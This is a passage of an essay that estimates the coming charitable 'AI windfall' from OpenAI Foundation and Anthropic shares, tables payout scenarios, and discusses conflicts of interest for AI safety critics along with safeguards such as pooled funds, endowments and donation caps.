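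The terms support grantees' independence, because the grants are unrestricted and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. The programme's purpose is less neutral. It supports nonprofits exploring how AI can help their communities, and a tenants' group that wanted landlords to stop using AI might struggle to fit that description.

The foundation's grants to newsrooms deserve more attention than their size suggests, because some of the recipients may one day report on OpenAI. Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to search public records, and the American Journalism Project passes money on to other local outlets. Nothing suggests that the foundation has tried to influence the newsrooms, and unrestricted grants give it less leverage than project grants would. But the foundation has the power to appoint OpenAI's board, so an editor who hopes for another grant has some reason to be careful when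 covering the company.

### How $370 billion becomes $37 billion a year

Most talk of an AI windfall is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who runs work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She added the OpenAI Foundation's stake of $220 billion to the roughly $150 billion she expected from Anthropic's founders and employees, for a total of about $370 billion. She assumed the foundation and the Anthropic donors would each pay out 10% a year, which gives $37 billion annually.

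Both numbers could easily be wrong, so the table shows what happens if share values or the payout rate halve. The last column uses 1.25% because a contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* said wealthy people have tended to give about 1% to 1.5% a year, even during earlier campaigns to encourage giving.

| Assets | 10% payout | 5% payout | 1.25% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
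| $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $185 billion | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

The 1.25% column is probably too low for the OpenAI Foundation, which exists to give money away. The historical rate also appears to describe wealthy people's giving in general, whereas Ransohoff counts only assets already set aside or promised for philanthropy. The same contributor also thought Ransohoff's figure could be a radical underestimate. Ransohoff said it could approach $100 billion if share values doubled and donors paid out faster.

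Updating her inputs resolves little. At Anthropic's offer price, the founders' pledge, the employee programme and the Public Benefit Fund total about $248 billion, well above the $150 billion she allowed for in May. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the total to $378 billion or $468 billion, depending on which valuation of OpenAI is right. At 10% a year, that would be $38 billion to $47 billion annually, but most of the Anthropic money won't be available until spring 2027 at the earliest.

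If share prices stood still, a 10% annual payout would also shrink the pool from $370 billion to about $218 billion after five years, and the next year's giving would be $22 billion, down from $37 billion in the first year. Rising prices could hide this effect for a long time.

People disagree about whether charities could use so much money. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, a reply to Ransohoff, counters that US philanthropy grew by $30 billion in one year. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes an argument that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that the country's 1.8 million nonprofits don't need a new system built by technologists.

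These replies are convincing for philanthropy as a whole. An extra $30 billion across 1.8 million nonprofits is less than $17,000 each. The replies are less relevant to AI safety, which has far fewer organisations and can't quickly train people to run more.

However, a small share of the windfall would be enough to transform AI safety. Manifund's figures imply about $1.85 billion for the field in 2026. Adding 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion would double that. If assets and the payout rate were both halved, doubling the field's funding would take 20%. At the $2.3 billion in the bottom corner of the table, it would take about 80%, which is very unlikely because these donors care about many other causes. At least one Anthropic founder, for example, plans to give to the government's Trump Accounts savings programme for children.

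Who controls the new money would matter as much as how much there is. If an extra $1.85 billion all went through Coefficient, it would control about 77% of the field's money, but its share would fall to 27% if the money went through new funders that made their own decisions. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new giving.

### Would critics depend on AI shares?

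TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. If their share prices fell, donors would have less to give, and groups that examine AI could lose funding just when people needed them most.

Suppose a group with a $10 million budget gets 60% of it from donors holding AI shares, and those donors give a fixed percentage of their assets each year. If the shares lose half their value, the group loses $3 million. A group with the same budget that got 10% of it from those donors would lose $500,000.

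The need for scrutiny at that moment would depend on why the shares fell. It would probably be greater after a serious accident. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, some risks might be less urgent. If they fell because rivals were selling equally powerful models more cheaply, companies would have less profit to spend on safety, and the need for scrutiny could be greater.

A group might also soften its criticism to protect the value of its own shares. This seems a smaller problem, because very few reports could move the price of a company worth more than $1 trillion. The donors' attachment to the company is likely to matter more. Employees who have spent years at Anthropic may believe that it is the most responsible AI company, and fund critics who mostly examine its competitors. The criticism could be accurate and still mislead the public about how the companies compare.

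There are good replies to these objections. Anthropic's employees know a lot about the dangers of AI, and they may be willing to support work that makes their employer uncomfortable. Once a charity sells donated shares, the gift's value no longer depends on the share price. The existing funding also has ties to AI companies. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company develops AI, and he and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson quoted by Pollard, they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit.

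METR can't use much of the new money because it refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies. These employees could instead pay for training courses and basic research, which would free Coefficient's money for groups that investigate AI companies. Those groups would avoid one conflict of interest but depend more on Coefficient.

### Safeguards

Donors could reduce the conflict by giving to allocators who make their own choices. An Anthropic employee might put money into a pooled fund whose committee can support critics of Anthropic without asking permission. The committee would still have to worry about losing next year's donation, so an irrevocable gift covering several years would protect it better. It would also help if the committee included people who had never worked for Coefficient or an AI company. Lewars suggests that donors with more than $100 million to give consider starting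 a new funder, ideally with others, and that smaller donors divide their money between established and growing funders.

An endowment would go further. A group that spent 4% of its endowment a year would need $250 million to support a $10 million budget indefinitely. Ten such endowments would cost $2.5 billion, less than 1% of the assets in Ransohoff's estimate. The protection would work only if the groups sold the AI shares and held a broader mix of investments. They would then miss out if AI shares kept rising, which some donors might find hard to accept.

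The drawback is that an endowed group doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is still useful, so Reich's complaint about foundations would apply to the critics as well. Giving a group enough money for ten years might be a better compromise, because the money would outlast most falls in share prices and the group would still have to make its case again. Donors who didn't want to give so much at once could base their annual gifts on the average value of their shares over three years. If the shares halved in the third year and donors kept the same payout rate, their giving would fall by 17% that year instead of 50%.

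Organisations can also limit what they accept, but they have to define the limit carefully. Suppose forty Anthropic employees each give $100,000 to a group with a $10 million budget. Each donor provides only 1% of the budget, but together they provide 40%. A useful cap would count their donations together, and could also include the company's match, which might otherwise be recorded under a different name.

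Caps and bans both rely on knowing where money comes from, which a donor-advised fund can hide. An investigator could refuse anonymous gifts above a certain size and ask the fund whether an adviser works for, or owns much stock in, a company the investigator examines. The investigator could then publish the total linked to each company without naming donors. Readers would learn how much of the investigator's budget came from the company it was criticising, and small donors could keep their privacy.
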